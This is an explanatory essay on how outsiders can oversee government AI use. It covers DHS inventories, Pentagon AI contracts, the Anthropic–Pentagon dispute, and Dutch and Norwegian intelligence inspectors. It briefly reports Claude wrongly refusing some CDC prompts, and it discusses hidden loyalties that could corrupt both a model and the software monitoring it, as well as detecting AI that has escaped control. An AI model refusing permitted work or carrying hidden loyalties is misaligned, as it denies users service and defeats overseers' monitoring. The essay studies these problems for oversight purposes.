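DHS posted a revised AI inventory in July 2026, three months after OMB's deadline for putting safeguards on high-impact uses. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares it with the January version. Customs and Border Protection had reclassified an identity app for travellers as not high-impact without giving a reason, and had deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. ICE moved its licence plate reader back to pilot status, where looser rules apply, and deleted its answers too. It also gave a start date of June 2025 for a high-impact tool that translates immigration interviews, although in January it had described the tool as not yet deployed.

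Someone who read only the July list would have missed most of these changes, but anyone who had saved the January list could find them. So outsiders need to keep their own dated copies, as Venezuela's opposition did with the tally sheets.

In *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue that DHS and ICE have not met even the Trump administration's own minimal standards of transparency. GAO was less critical in February, when it found that DHS's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But an agency can provide all the required information and still tell the public very little. FedScoop reported that ICE officers were already using Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app, while ICE was still working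 on the app's impact assessment. In a later update, ICE answered the question about monitoring for harm to civil rights by stating that it had set up sufficient protocols, but it gave no results from them.

The agency also decides which uses are high-impact, and so how much it has to disclose. For example, DHS describes ELITE, a tool that the software company Palantir built for ICE, as producing standardised address data. DHS says that ELITE is not a principal basis for legally significant decisions, which keeps it out of the high-impact category. Internal ICE documents seen by the news site 404 Media describe a more powerful tool that maps potential deportation targets, provides dossiers on individuals and scores how likely each address is to be current. Officers' sworn testimony since then and later reporting indicate that ICE also uses ELITE to find "target rich" areas, according to *From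 Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026).

Both accounts could be partly true. Officers may check every lead before acting on it, as DHS says they do, and the tool could still largely determine which streets they visit. A reader of the inventory would have had no reason to suspect any of this, which became known only through a leak and testimony from witnesses who could not refuse to answer.

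### The uses that stay off the lists

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish inventories of their AI uses, and other agencies can leave out AI that is part of a national security system. These exemptions cover most military and intelligence uses of AI. Outsiders know about those uses largely from announcements the government chooses to make.

In *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from May 2026, the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The department also said that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its official AI platform, within five months, and that they had sent tens of millions of prompts and deployed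 hundreds of thousands of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

Publicity about the military's AI platform shows outsiders who the suppliers are, roughly how many people use the platform, and that the military wants AI for operations as well as paperwork. It does not show which model helps to choose targets, who can change that model's instructions, what the model would refuse to do, or who decides whether a use is lawful. The suppliers may not know much more, because they often cannot see how a government customer uses their models.

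Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February, according to GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*. NASA listed 425 in the public inventory. The number of uses is a poor measure of state AI power, since NASA clearly doesn't have more power through AI than the armed forces. A tally would count a program that sorts maintenance requests the same as Maven, which finds and identifies objects in imagery and video for military commands.

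GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's own principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. Ten selected cases cannot show how common these gaps are, but the public learned more about military safeguards from this audit than from the inventories, because Congress had requested it and the auditors published what they could.

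In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that could give parts of the government a head start in using new AI. National security agencies will run a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its public release. Selected "trusted partners" may also get early access. The scheme is voluntary, and the government cannot block a release.

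The order's stated purpose is cybersecurity. A month of early access could help hospitals and banks fix weaknesses before criminals find them, but it could also help an intelligence agency break into other people's computers. Early access of this kind is a mild, temporary version of the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe as a risk factor for coups. Outsiders will know when the company released the model, but not necessarily who had already used it or for what.

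The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since it probably tests how well a model can attack computer systems. But after each release, the government could publish which agencies had early access and for how long. An adversary would learn very little from that, because the model would already be public.

### Looking for AI in published documents

Outsiders can also look for evidence that the government did not mean to provide, as Atkinson and O'Bryan did in their July 2026 study of AI-written text. They collected 3,068 documents from six Chinese and four American sources, taking up to 100 per source from each of 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026, and stopping in late April 2026. The 2021 documents predate ChatGPT, so any AI writing the detector found in them would almost certainly be a false alarm.

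The detector, Pangram, divides a document into passages and classifies each one. It then scores the document from 0 to 1 by the share of its text that appears to be AI-generated. A source's score is the average of its documents' scores.

| Source | Documents from 2026 | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper (commentary) | 100 | 0.14 | 0.09–0.21 |
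| Cyberspace Administration of China | 100 | 0.13 | 0.07–0.19 |
| Chinese science ministry | 42 | 0.11 | 0.02–0.21 |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 0.10 | 0.04–0.17 |
| DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (news) | 13 | 0.08 | 0.00–0.20 |
| US Federal Register | 86 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.03 |
| Chinese State Council documents | 19 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Chinese official policy commentary | 100 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
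| Other Chinese ministries' documents | 65 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
| White House science office | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.00 |

Only the first four intervals exclude zero. To compare the countries, Atkinson and O'Bryan averaged the scores of each country's sources, weighting them equally. China's average was 0.07 (interval 0.02 to 0.12) and the United States' was 0.05 (interval 0.01 to 0.11). The intervals overlap so much that the study is not good evidence that Chinese officials use AI more.

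In the US, the signs of AI use came from publications some distance from policymaking. The White House science office and the Federal Register, the government's official journal of rules and notices, showed no significant sign of it, while in China a regulator that writes AI rules and the ministry that runs science policy both did. But the White House figure comes from only five documents. Its interval has no width because it was estimated by resampling those documents, which all scored zero. An office that used AI for a third of its posts would still have about a 13% chance of publishing five in a row without it.

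Pangram has done well in independent tests, but few have covered Chinese. The researchers disclose that Pangram partly funded the study. *Military Review* mostly publishes essays by serving officers and defence researchers, with a disclaimer that their views are not necessarily the army's, so a high score there shows that some contributors write with AI, not that the army has adopted it for any particular use.

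The bigger problem is that the AI uses that matter most for state power do not produce published prose. A targeting system produces coordinates or a list of names, which stay on a classified network. A surveillance system might scan a million messages and produce only an alert. An agency could therefore score zero while using AI to watch an entire city, and another could score highly just because its press officers draft with AI. The score may still be weakly related to other uses of AI, since staff who draft with it every day will probably find other uses for it. But for the American military, that adds little to the department's own announcement of 1.3 million users.

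The test would also be easy to evade. A ministry could buy the detector and rewrite its documents until they passed, ban AI from published text while allowing it everywhere else, or take documents down. The researchers could not recover a 2025 announcement of ethics guidelines from China's science ministry because the page and both linked files had disappeared. They had to collect everything from that ministry and from *PLA Daily* through the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages.

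Atkinson and O'Bryan recognise most of these limits. They suggest testing a fixed set of sources every month, under rules published in advance, and searching procurement records or interviewing people if the score rises. Researchers have already found Chinese army procurement notices from late 2025 for tools based on the Chinese model DeepSeek. Such notices are much better evidence of military use than a suspicious paragraph in a newspaper, because they show what the army wanted to buy.

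### A watchdog that needs no invitation

Forethought proposes an organisation that would do this kind of work full-time. It would track executive orders, agency directives, emergency declarations, purchases and decisions to reclassify information. It would also systematically file freedom of information requests for contracts, deployment decisions and usage logs, and publish the important findings. The proposal cites the Federation of American Scientists as a precedent. Contributors to the atomic bomb project founded the federation in 1945, and its researchers' public estimates of the world's nuclear arsenals became a standard reference.

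Such a watchdog could start immediately, and some of its tasks would cost little. Saving every version of every inventory would have exposed the changes at DHS within hours. The watchdog should also track reclassification decisions, because when an agency decides to hide information that used to be public, that suggests where to look next.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists about a related problem, detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. They rate procurement records and budgets as easy to monitor but only moderately informative. Outsiders cannot access many of the most revealing traces, such as a model's internal activity records, and they see less when an organisation moves AI from a commercial cloud to its own machines. If that holds for governments too, public sources will be least informative about classified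 networks. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open-source monitoring should complement other methods rather than replace them.

The Kenyan citizen election observer group ELOG and the civic group that sent observers to Moscow's polling stations in 2011 did not have to wait for their governments to invite a foreign mission. Local groups can also keep working between elections, after foreign observers have gone home. A domestic AI watchdog would have the same advantages, and in the United States it could publish without anyone's approval, unlike the Venezuelan observer groups in 2024.

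But citizen observers depend on the state more than they may seem to. ELOG needed a full list of polling stations and permission to watch the count. The American watchdog would have a partial list of AI systems and no right to watch anyone use them. Its closest substitute is the Freedom of Information Act. The agency searches its own files and first decides what to black out, and the law exempts properly classified information. A requester who disagrees can sue, but the agency may have replaced the system by the time a judge rules.

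The people affected by the AI, and their lawyers, are probably the closest equivalent to polling-station observers. Testimony under oath helped reveal how ICE uses ELITE. A watchdog could collect such testimony from courts around the country, much as ELOG collected reports from polling stations. The sample would not be random, because most people never challenge an arrest or deportation in a way that forces an officer to explain how it began. It would also include hardly any testimony about military targeting abroad, because the people affected rarely reach an American court.

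Forethought itself accepts that the work might be especially hard in classified domains, "which may sadly be the most relevant", and is unsure how much difference it would make. A watchdog would probably do the most good with immigration enforcement and welfare, where people can see the effects and bring cases to court. It could also give legislators specific questions to ask about the classified systems, even if it never saw the answers.

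### Making the government keep logs

All of these methods fail if the government keeps no record. In its guidance, the National Archives tells agencies to keep AI inputs and results that they rely on for decisions or official business. But each agency decides when a use stops being a personal convenience and becomes a federal record, according to *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026).

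In October 2026, the senior Democrats on two House committees, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House how it preserves records of AI use. They cited press reports that Trump had spent hours talking to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, and asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of President Nicolás Maduro. They also said faulty AI advice may have led to a US strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 123 children. An investigator could test that suspicion only if the military had recorded what the system recommended and what the officers did next.

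Forethought proposes requiring comprehensive logs of government AI use and making them federal records by law, so that agencies could no longer treat an inconvenient conversation as a private note. A useful log would identify the user, the model version, its instructions, the data it consulted and its answer. For decisions about force or arrest, it should also record whether a human changed anything. The legislation would need to cover the president's office explicitly, because presidential records come under a separate law. It would also need to forbid officials from doing government work on personal accounts.

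Federal records are not automatically public, and logs from a classified network would stay classified, so the public would benefit mainly through auditors, courts and congressional committees. Agencies could reasonably object that a complete log would be a valuable target for foreign spies. It would also contain sensitive details about the people officials had searched for. Keeping the logs in several separate stores and recording every access would reduce these risks but not remove them.

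Reviewers would also have a lot to read. If "tens of millions" of prompts means 30 million, users of GenAI.mil sent about 200,000 a day. Reading them all would take about 400 reviewers, each covering 500 a day. A department of that size could afford them, but the agents' logs would be far longer. Forethought therefore suggests that software flag suspicious activity to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. That body should choose and control the software. If the agency supplied it, or if it ran on the same model it was checking, a hidden loyalty could affect both the software and the model being checked.

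Someone would also have to make agencies hand over the logs, and GAO's recent experience is discouraging. It spent 18 months auditing how the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had handled personal data. Four agencies gave it incomplete information and two did not engage with it (Bracken, 2026, *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*). GAO could not tell whether the public's data had been safe.

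Kenya's judges held a similar refusal against the electoral commission. Congress could do something comparable by barring an agency from spending money on any AI system whose logs it will not show to auditors with the right clearances. Forethought points out that Congress has to pass bills for the military and the intelligence agencies every year, and that adding provisions to those bills is easier than passing a new law. The president could veto such a bill, but that would put its other provisions at risk.

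## Anthropic and the Pentagon: the supplier as a possible monitor

The company that builds an AI model knows more about it than an outside auditor could learn in a few weeks, because it chose the training data, tested the model before release and decided what the model should refuse to do. If the company also set conditions on how a government could use the model, it might watch for breaches and report them. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, insisted on two such conditions for the US military, and the Pentagon responded by barring it from defence work.

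### Two conditions in a contract

From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not regard these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

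That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and officials asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

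On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the second would have treated a supposed security risk as essential to national security.

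Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic. The designation had never been publicly applied to an American company, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*.

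### Two laws, two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, issued an injunction suspending the first designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the second. Its *Order* (2026) weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war. Anthropic could keep working for civilian agencies but could not take on new Pentagon contracts.

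On 27 August Lin ruled that the first designation was unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also held that the law covers covert sabotage by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about a contract. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, replied correctly that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", because the second designation was still in force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. By 11 September the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

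The appeals court upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). It applied a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority held that the supplier's motive was irrelevant, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

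Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

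### What the supplier can see

In an ordinary commercial service, a customer's requests pass through computers run by the supplier or its cloud partner. Anthropic's software can screen requests as they arrive and sometimes block harmful ones. In 2025, however, the commercial version of Claude wrongly refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

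Anthropic hands over the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors for use on a classified network, then loses access to it. In an April filing, the company told the appeals court that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was on those networks (Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026)). Lin accepted Anthropic's unrebutted evidence that it cannot read the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it.

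Michael's original risk memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government later backed away from that claim.

Anthropic therefore had no way to check whether the Pentagon was keeping to the two conditions. If an analyst had used Claude to sift through millions of Americans' phone records, the company would have found out only if somebody told it. Claude Gov records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the software that produces them cannot block anything.

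The Pentagon objected when Anthropic did ask about a particular use. According to media reports in the court record, the company raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about its technology's role in the 3 January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic has suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use. Michael still cited the episode as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its software running. Asking officials awkward questions is part of an election observer's job, but a supplier that can be punished for it will probably stop asking.

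A supplier has much more influence before delivery. The appeals court's majority pointed out that the Pentagon will keep needing new versions of its AI, and that Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each new Claude in training. A supplier could train a model to refuse to fire a weapon unless a human had approved the target. Unless someone retrained the model or got round the refusal, it would still work on a network the supplier could not see, but no one outside would learn that an officer had tried to fire without approval.

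The same influence would let a supplier plant a hidden loyalty, so a public monitor would have to examine suppliers as well as rely on them. The government's own lawyers made a good case for independent testing in July, when they told Lin that AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them like physical hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so the Pentagon has the same problem with the models that replaced it.

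### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that backed the government in the appeals court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that it cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

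This would be a serious objection whoever was president. Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive, and the next one might use the same power to block an operation that was bad for business. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack could not wait for that call. A supplier can also add conditions later. At the appeals court hearing in May, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*.

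But "veto" overstates Anthropic's power. It could not have stopped an operation on a network it could not reach, and could have responded to a breach only by complaining, suing or no longer supplying new versions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the two limits. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also said that, as far as it knew, the limits had not affected any government mission.

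The contract terms mattered because little else limited the Pentagon's use of AI. The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes defence, and Senator Gillibrand's bill has not passed. A promise to use AI only lawfully adds no limits beyond the law itself, and government lawyers often interpret surveillance law in secret. A contract at least puts a specific limit in writing, which an auditor or a worried official could later cite.

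Thayer's argument that accountable officials should set the terms of war supports a statute more than it supports having no limits. Congress is elected, and its limits would apply to every supplier. They would also stay in force after a change of contractor, whereas Anthropic's did not.

### What rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. Axios reported that other model-makers had accepted the "all lawful use" standard, and the eight companies in the May 2026 agreements were to supply AI for "lawful operational use". Amodei told his staff in a message that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". He may have been right, but he was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI was a competitor that had just won the business.

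The public still cannot properly compare what the companies promised. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept, an investigative news site, obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. They cover July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Many pages are heavily redacted. The documents include a contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks, but in September The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents.

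Contract terms are therefore a weak form of oversight. Companies and officials negotiate them in private, and the supplier cannot see whether a customer on a classified network obeys them. If one company refuses, the government can go to another. Anthropic's refusal deprived the Pentagon of a supplier it had praised, but did not stop it from using AI for the purposes Anthropic had ruled out.

### Measured against the guarantee of no reprisals

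The Declaration of Principles protects people who work for an election mission, or give it information, from reprisals. Anthropic was not an observer and was negotiating over its own product. Ending its contract would not have been a reprisal in this sense because, as Lin acknowledged, a government can choose what software to buy.

The government went much further. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the transition. Hegseth's order would have cut the company off from any business that also worked for the military, and the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this. Michael wrote the risk memo while he was negotiating the contract, although the Pentagon's regulations assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. In it, he cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason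 the risk had grown. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

The two courts disagree about whether this was retaliation. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI. Lin had evidence of motive beyond the contract dispute, including the posts by Trump and Hegseth, and her reading seems to fit those posts better. But the appeals court was reviewing only the second designation, and its ruling keeps Anthropic out of Pentagon work.

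Even if the appeals court is right about the motive, its ruling would discourage a supplier from acting as a monitor. The Pentagon can exclude a company without showing bad intent and, if the matter is urgent, can hear the company's objections afterwards. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic complained that it had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

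Anthropic could at least afford a long lawsuit, and it had something the government wanted. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation, White House officials were talking with Amodei about how to work together on Mythos, the company's new model. A small supplier with one government customer would probably just sign.

A supplier would be a poor observer even if it were fully protected from reprisals. It takes money from the government it would be reporting on, and election missions should not take money from the governments they observe. It would also be reporting on its own product, so it would have an obvious reason to blame any failure on how the customer had used it.

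### What a public monitor could still use

A supplier could be more useful as a witness, starting with its documents. Its delivery records would show which version of a model it had handed over, to whom and when. Outsiders lack a list of the systems, and these records would give a monitor part of it. The supplier could also give inspectors a hash of the delivered model to check against the one in use. If the military gets the model through a contractor such as Palantir, the monitor would need the contractor's records too.

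The supplier also has its own test results and receives feedback from the Pentagon's evaluators, who give each new model prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and humans. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the evaluators' requests for changes. Those requests might show what the military wanted the model to stop refusing. A monitor with a copy of the model could repeat the tests without access to a classified network. But the monitor would still have to find out separately what instructions, data and weapons the military had connected to the model after delivery.

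Suppliers could also help inspectors who did get access to the network. Claude Gov's risk scores stay on the government's side, but Anthropic could explain how the software calculates them and what it tends to miss. Inspectors could then use the scores to decide which of the millions of prompts to read first.

Staff testimony may be the most valuable evidence. Much of what the public knows about how the Pentagon receives and tests Claude comes from a declaration that Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, gave to Lin's court. The government disputed Anthropic's case but relied on the same declaration to describe its own testing. Engineers who adapt models for military customers could say more, though many would need legal permission to discuss classified work with a monitor.

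The law would also have to protect their employers. A rule against sacking whistleblowers does little good if the government can blacklist the company instead. Congress could forbid agencies that award contracts or assess supply chain risks from penalizing a supplier over information given to a monitor. A company that suspected a breach would need a quick hearing before its exclusion took effect, since Anthropic's customers began looking for alternatives within days.

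Making the disclosures compulsory for every supplier would be safer still. If all suppliers had to file the same delivery records and test results, no company would have to volunteer, and the government could not escape scrutiny by switching to a more discreet rival. The rule would not cover models that the military had trained itself or downloaded for free, because no supplier would be involved to file the records.

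## Maven, the Netherlands and Norway: inspectors cleared to see secrets

Once the Pentagon has installed a supplier's model on a classified network, the supplier can no longer see how anyone uses it. State inspectors with security clearances can question the operators and read the logs. But the law forbids them to repeat much of what they learn, so the public may hear very little even when an inspection goes well.

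### One secret recommendation about Maven

Maven is the US military's best-known AI system for intelligence and targeting. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to find and track objects in surveillance footage, because analysts watching screens all day got tired and missed things. It has grown into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that puts many sources of intelligence on one map, tracks targets and recommends weapons. The system has cut the time between detecting a target and attacking it from hours to minutes or less, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. In a public demonstration in March 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, showed how three clicks turn something on the screen into a "detection". The system then proposes ways to deal with it, and the operator picks one.

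All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, now use Maven. Maven helped the military strike thousands of targets in quick succession early in the war with Iran, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.

Large US agencies have an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can demand the agency's records and who reports to both Congress and the agency's head. On 11 February 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general issued a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps, had integrated Maven. The NGA had run part of the programme since about 2022.

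The inspector general's office, DoD OIG, lists its *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* with a notice that the report contains classified information and that no redacted version is available. In a public database of inspectors' reports, the line for the evaluation's only recommendation reads "Report is Classified". The entry shows that the recommendation is open and not marked as significant, but outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluators found that Maven confuses one kind of building with another or only that some paperwork was missing.

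Four weeks later the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to move the administration and oversight of the Maven Smart System from the NGA to Stanley's office by the end of September. The secret recommendation may have prompted the move, or the move may have taken responsibility for the problem away from the agency that was supposed to fix it. When DefenseScoop asked about the transition, the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security.

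There is a good case for keeping most of such a report secret, since an enemy who knew what Maven misses would know how to hide. The case for concealing even the subject of the evaluation is weaker, since the Government Accountability Office published general findings about ten Pentagon AI systems.

### The Netherlands: approval before, inspection during and after

The Dutch have a civilian intelligence service, the AIVD, and a military one, the MIVD. Two independent bodies check that they obey the law.

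The first, known as the TIB, works in advance. Before a service can use most of its more intrusive powers, such as hacking or intercepting cables, the responsible minister must give permission and the TIB must then find that permission lawful. The TIB assessed 4,445 requests in 2024, or about 85 a week, and more in 2025.

The second body, the CTIVD, checks how the services use their powers. It has direct access to all relevant information and systems, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). Intelligence staff must answer its questions, under oath if necessary. It can hire outside experts and enter any premises, though it needs the resident's consent to enter a private home. It meets the services' chief information officers every quarter. At least twice a year, it samples the services' systems to check how they decide whether to keep a newly found software flaw secret. It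 must announce formal investigations to ministers and parliament, so they can't be a surprise, but its permanent access partly makes up for that.

Most of the CTIVD's judgements are not binding. For example, it found that some of the services' cybersecurity partnerships with companies had no legal basis, but the ministers disagreed. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 gave it binding powers in a few areas. If a minister unlawfully extends the use of a large dataset, the CTIVD can have the data destroyed, though the minister can appeal to the highest administrative court.

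The same law allowed the services to act faster against countries with offensive cyber programmes, partly by replacing some of the TIB's advance checks with continuous supervision by the CTIVD. The government had promised the CTIVD ten extra staff in 2022, but the CTIVD had no office space for them. The Dutch government's *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025) explains that the TIB refused to assess requests for operations that the CTIVD could not supervise. As a result, the services could not fully use several of their new powers until October 2025, 15 months after the law took effect.

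The law lets the services run automated analysis on data from bulk interception, which collects the communications of many people who are not suspects. As of December 2025, they had never done so, because the TIB and the CTIVD disagreed with them about how the analysis should work. Few other monitors of state AI are likely to have held up an analytical tool before its first use.

In its June 2026 *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD*, the CTIVD found a more ordinary problem. Some departments were using bulk datasets for support tasks without applying the rules on how long to keep the data and who could see it. Bulk datasets are large collections, such as a telephone company's list of subscribers, in which most people are of no interest to the services. The CTIVD gives improving models or applications as an example of a support task. It ruled the practice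 unlawful, although it accepted that only a small number of staff could see the data.

In *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in order* (2026), the digital rights group Bits of Freedom concluded that the services appear to be training their own AI on people's data. This is plausible, but it goes further than the CTIVD did. The ministers replied that the datasets were mostly technical and contained very little personal data, but they accepted in the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* that the practice had no legal basis. They did not promise to stop it, and proposed talks with the CTIVD about what to do until a new intelligence law is ready.

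The CTIVD also found that some employees could still open restricted datasets after losing their authorisation, and that logs were too poor to establish reliably who had used what. The interior minister, Pieter Heerma, later acknowledged that the CTIVD had reported similar shortcomings before (Heerma (2026)). Those reports dated from 2020.

The CTIVD is still at an early stage in examining AI in general. Although its inspectors have access to every relevant system, they first had to find out what AI the two services used. In September 2025 the CTIVD announced an exploratory study to get a rough picture of how the services use AI and automated analysis, and of the risks to citizens. It would decide afterwards whether to investigate the legality of particular uses.

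### Norway: searches that the services don't see

Norway's EOS Committee oversees all the country's intelligence, surveillance and security services. Parliament elects its seven members, who may not be sitting legislators or former employees of the services. Five of the current members have political backgrounds in different parties, and the other two have legal and technological expertise. The members work part-time, most of them about one day a week, and have a permanent secretariat. In 2025 the committee carried out 18 inspections and spent about 52 million kroner, according to its *Annual report for 2025* (2026).

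The committee can search the services' computer systems directly and does not tell them what it has searched for, which makes it harder for the services to guess what to conceal. At the Norwegian Intelligence Service (NIS), which works on foreign intelligence, the committee and its staff have their own access cards and a room with several workstations.

The committee's access has one large gap, which is that it may not see what the NIS defines as "particularly sensitive information". This includes the identities of human sources and some operations abroad. The NIS regularly tells the committee how much information falls into this category, and must let the committee see it once it no longer qualifies. An AI system used only in such an operation could remain hidden from the inspectors for years.

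The committee paid particular attention to the NIS's use of AI in 2025, but it thought a problem with a simpler kind of automation was serious enough for a special report to parliament. The NIS copies communications that cross Norway's border through fibre-optic cables. The law lets it store metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when, in bulk for up to 18 months. It may store the content of messages only for specific targets, with a court's permission. The software that separates metadata from content had been putting the subject lines of emails in the metadata store.

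Both the committee and the NIS agree that a subject line is content, so storing it was illegal. The EOS Committee's *Special report from the Parliament Appointed Committee for Intelligence Oversight* (2025) traces how slowly the problem went away:

- In December 2024 the committee asked how the NIS made sure that its metadata store contained only metadata.
- In January 2025 the NIS switched off a software module that was saving subject lines.
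- In April an internal check found two more modules doing the same thing.
- The NIS went on storing data over the summer while it investigated, and switched off the last of these functions around the start of September.
- In mid-September it deleted the whole dataset without first counting the subject lines.

As a result, nobody will ever know how large the breach was. Part of the cause was software the NIS had bought, which its makers had not designed for Norwegian law. This is likely to be a common problem with AI.

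The head of the NIS saw the case as proof that oversight works. He pointed out that the service's own controls had found the subject lines, that analysts had never used them, and that the committee could follow the repairs almost as they happened. His view is mostly fair, although the committee asked its question a month before the service found the problem.

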